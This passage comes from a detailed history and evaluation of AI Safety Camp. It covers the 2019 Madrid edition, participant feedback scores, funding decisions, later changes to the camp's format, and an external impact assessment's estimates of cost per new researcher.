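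Applying the estimate to 2018 is risky because all three editions were online. A commenter who attended in 2018 said the main benefit was encouragement and reduced uncertainty, which they thought would work much better in person. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort needed it. But AI safety was a smaller field in 2018, and Arb Research suspected that the early camps attracted people who were already more committed. These differences push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which matters more.

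The assessment wasn't fully independent either. The camp's organizers commissioned it, and two of Arb Research's directors were alumni. One of them, Gavin Leech, had been on the gridworld team in Gran Canaria. He was also the assessment's example of a typical researcher for whom the camp had been pivotal. The lead investigator worked independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment before publication.

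Better evidence would come from comparing participants with similar people who did not attend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published such a comparison. She proposed tracking and comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place and those who narrowly got one. This would be difficult for the 2018 camps alone, because Prague turned down 20 applicants and Gran Canaria at most seven, and only some of them would have narrowly missed a place. Even a clear difference in careers would not show whether employers would otherwise have filled the same jobs with equally good people.

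## What the organizers changed afterwards

The third camp met in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019, and most of its organizers had been involved in Prague. Heidecke and Němcová had helped organize Prague, and Ellen had advised. David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Brandon Perry and Tomáš Gavenčiak had all been on Prague research teams. The eighth organizer, Sabrina Kavanagh, may be the "Sabrina" listed on the Human Preference Types team. Seven of the eight also attended as participants, according to AI Safety Camp's edition record.

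The organizers accepted 40 of the 69 people who applied to the Madrid camp, and 28 came. They worked in nine teams, so the average team grew only slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 people. The share of accepted applicants who did not come rose to 30%. The camp cost about €21,000, or €750 per participant, over a third more than Prague.

### The Madrid plan and its scores

In his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, Heidecke promised several weeks of online work and nine days in person, on "tightly-defined research projects". Advisors from AI safety and strategy organizations would help make the proposals tractable and relevant, which the founders had already planned in *AI Safety Research Camp* in February 2018. The tightly defined projects seem like a response to the Prague complaints about proposals with no research question, but Heidecke didn't say they were. LessWrong's page of camp posts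 includes an announcement for Prague but none for Madrid, so it is hard to tell how topic selection and preparation differed in practice.

Madrid participants did rate those stages higher than Prague participants had:

| Average score out of 5 | Prague | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Topic generation | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| Preparation phase | 3.33 | 3.85 |
| Team formation | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Research sprint | 4.48 | 4.23 |
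| Own team | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| Camp overall | 4.76 | 4.46 |

If the Madrid answers were as spread out as the Prague ones, the rises in topic generation and preparation were each a little over twice their standard error, which would happen by chance about one time in thirty. The changes in team formation and the research sprint could easily be noise. The fall in the overall score may well be real, but it is harder to judge because Prague's answers were all 4s and 5s and Madrid's probably varied more. A quarter of the participants were organizers, so some respondents may have been rating their own work.

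Two other questions are difficult to compare because the organizers changed the scale. In Prague, a 3 meant the preparation was the right intensity, while in Madrid the best answer was a 5. The organizers multiplied the Prague average by 5/3, which turned 2.57 into 4.28 and made Madrid's 4.15 look like a slight decline. This conversion doesn't work, because "too little" and "too much" cancel out in an average. On socializing, for example, four Prague respondents had too little and three had too much, but the average was exactly 3, which converts to a perfect 5.

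A fairer method is to convert each answer separately, counting a 3 as a 5, a 2 or 4 as a 3, and a 1 or 5 as a 1. Prague then gets 3.76 for intensity, so Madrid's 4.15 was an improvement, in line with its higher score for preparation as a whole. For socializing, Prague gets 4.24 and Madrid 3.31, which is still a large fall but much smaller than the 1.69 points in the edition record.

The organizers later called Madrid "probably our least well-organised edition" in the edition record, and reported mixed reactions from the more advanced participants. An experienced researcher had roughly concluded that it was "on the edge of fundable". In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for the 11th edition, Ellen ranked Madrid and the fourth edition lowest in quality. He explained that he had been burned out and that the Madrid camp had been spread across rooms in a hotel. He also blamed a very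 small budget, but Prague had run on less money per person.

The list of outputs has nine entries from Prague and four from Madrid. The Madrid entries include a paper on wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing its task, and software from the Modeling Cooperation team, which later received about $240,000 in grants. The organizers' list of funded projects includes at least one from each of the first nine camps except Prague. So a camp's scores were a poor predictor of whether its projects would continue.

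### The spring 2019 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $25,000, or about €22,000 at the time, so the grant probably accounts for nearly all of the €21,980 that Madrid received. Heidecke offered the teams' output and the follow-up questionnaires as measures of impact, and linked to the feedback from the first two camps.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, had heard broadly good things from past participants. From the material he had seen, he thought the camp steered people toward a technical approach with rigorous reasoning and clear explanations. He also thought people in Europe had too few opportunities to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he was "not really sure" whether he had observed significant positive outcomes from the earlier camps, which he said might be because he had become less connected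 to the European community.

He thought the shortage of alternatives in Europe also made the grant riskier. The camp might become the main place for alignment work there, and if its quality was too low, the damage could last. He worried most about conflict. The reviews he had read suggested that conflict had negatively affected many participants at earlier camps, and he thought a more serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do great harm. He wanted people who didn't get along with the organizers or other participants to have another route into the field.

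Nicole Ross, who worked on another grant program at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had similar concerns. Very talented people might form a low opinion of AI safety if they had a bad experience or found the other participants much weaker. Residential events also carry a risk of harm such as sexual harassment, and she thought the organizers might need extra support to handle it.

Habryka still considered the grant a good bet, because its cost was small compared with the impact he expected. He wanted to talk to the organizers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report lists another $41,000 for the camp. That money probably paid for the fourth edition, since AI Safety Camp credited the fund with covering room and board in its announcement, and the edition record shows income of $40,014.

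### Senior researchers at the start

Another program, the AI Safety Research Program, used a different order of events. According to its *AISRP 2019*, the program ran from October 2019 to March 2020 and required every applicant to write a research proposal. It accepted 20 of the 44 applicants. They spent two weeks commenting on one another's ideas online, then met for a five-day workshop at a farm near Oxford. Ten senior researchers came for all or part of the workshop to give talks and discuss the proposals. The participants formed six teams only at the end of the workshop.

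The teams had two more weeks to finish their proposals and ten weeks to work on them remotely. They then met again for an eight-day retreat near Prague, where each produced a draft technical report and a plan for further work. They had three more weeks to complete the drafts.

For the Prague camp, people had chosen topics over video calls with strangers, and some had struggled to get expert advice. The AI Safety Research Program settled topics and teams in person, with experts present. It was also a bigger commitment for everyone, with two trips and several months of work, and needed far more of senior researchers' time than the camp's founders had thought they could get.

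It is unclear whether the program grew out of the camp, and its description doesn't mention AI Safety Camp. The two seem to have had a financial connection, because the camp's organizers noted that €994 left over from Madrid stayed in the account of the Czech effective altruism association, though they didn't know whether the program had used it. The same association had helped organize the Prague camp. These links suggest that some of the same people were involved in both.

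### Who chose the topics

The fourth AI Safety Camp was planned for Toronto in May 2020, but the pandemic forced it online, where 24 people worked in six teams. The camp spent only $11,162 of its income, so money can't have been its main problem, despite Ellen's remark about shoestring budgets. The fifth edition was also online and lasted about four months. Respondents rated topic generation 4.11 in the fourth edition and 4.06 in the fifth. The organizers then stopped asking about that stage, so Prague's score for it remains the lowest recorded.

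In the sixth edition, in 2022, mentors picked the topics. The average score for mentors and feedback rose from 3.58 to 4.11, but only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the form. The seventh edition returned to Loutí in October 2022 as a small invitation-only event with 11 researchers on site. It cost about $2,000 per person, and the organizers collected feedback only in conversation.

Starting with the eighth edition, in 2023, research leads brought their own projects. The organizers admitted 14 new leads from 22 applicants, and then 65 other people joined the teams. In the call for the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp required leads to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety program. The organizers told leads, "Your project is totally in your hands," and the leads read the applications for their teams, chose the members and guided the work.

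In this format, newcomers apply to a project that somebody has already defined, and each team has a person responsible for keeping it going. Prague respondents had asked for both. However, the change came four years and several other formats after Prague, and the organizers have given a different reason for liking it. In a comment on Arb Research's assessment, Linsefors explained that the camp sets a lower bar for its leads than programs with well-known mentors do, so it can host many more projects. The disadvantage, she acknowledged, is that some leads are still learning how to lead.

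The camp grew quickly, to 29 teams in the ninth edition and 31 in the tenth. Five of the ninth edition's projects stopped early or at the end of the camp. Participants' satisfaction didn't clearly improve. On a question the organizers introduced when the camp went online, the average was 4.16 in the sixth edition, 3.88 in the eighth and 4.05 in the ninth. Participants' satisfaction with their own productivity stayed at about 3.5.

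Respondents' average rating of how likely they were to contact someone from another team for help fell steadily, from 3.28 in the fourth edition to 2.50 by the eighth and ninth. Living together for ten days had made it easy to meet people from other teams, and the online camps don't seem to have had a good substitute. Larger numbers may have contributed too, since participants can't get to know 120 people over Slack.

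By the time of the fundraiser for the 11th edition, Habryka had become skeptical of the camp, and other commenters cited his view that its quality had dropped. Linsefors guessed that, with the new format, he judged the camp more by its individual projects. She expected people to disagree about which projects were useful, and said the organizers accepted any that met a minimum standard. Chris Leong, who had participated in the camp and led a project, supported it but wanted stricter selection, because he thought newcomers were badly placed to judge which directions were worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that every project already had to have a sensible explanation of how it would help.

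### The Arb Research assessment

The camp had changed a great deal by January 2024, when Arb Research published the impact assessment that the organizers had commissioned for $10,000. The career tracking behind the 5–10% estimate covered only the fourth to sixth editions, so it left out both the Prague camp and the research-lead format.

A separate survey covered every edition but got only 24 replies from 249 participants. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The four make up 17% of respondents, but people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey. If nobody else had changed course because of the camp, the share of all participants would be 1.6%. The investigators trusted the career tracking more, and gave their 5–10% range a 70% chance of being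 right.

They estimated that each additional researcher would cost $12,000–30,000. They assumed 100 participants a year and divided the organizers' proposed annual budgets, from $60,000 to $300,000, by the expected number of new researchers. Less cautious combinations of the same figures give a range of $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to people learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant produced a researcher, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher.

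These are costs for a future online camp with paid organizers. The same calculation for Prague gives roughly €5,500–11,000 per researcher, but it uses a conversion rate from different camps and leaves out the organizers' unpaid work.

The assessment also omitted some possible benefits. A commenter from MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with established mentors, wrote that much of MATS's value came from speeding up people who would have entered the field anyway. The commenter also thought Arb Research should have counted the experience that programs give to research leads, whom the field badly needs. JJ Hepburn, who attended the Madrid camp and helped organize the next one, may be an example of someone the camp sped up. Hepburn estimated that it had brought forward a full-time job in AI safety by at least 18 months. However, that testimonial appeared on a fundraising page, where few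 disappointed participants would have posted.

### The 2026 edition

The most recent edition, the 11th, ran online from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp's call for team members offered a choice of pre-selected projects, ranging from technical research to a YouTube channel. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, reports 27 projects and an expected workload of ten hours a week, with weekly meetings.

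Ten hours a week is the most the founders had planned for the preparation phase in 2018. The online camp therefore resembles a longer version of that phase, which Prague participants found too light, with a project lead and regular meetings added and the residential sprint removed.

The organizers now do more work on projects before the teams form. In their invitation to lead a project in 2026, they provided a proposal template and offered to help applicants improve their proposals. Leads could use somebody else's idea as long as they understood it and knew why they wanted to work on it. In early 2026, AI Safety Camp was raising money for a 12th edition, with a basic budget of up to $126,000. For that edition, the organizers intended to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously before accepting it.
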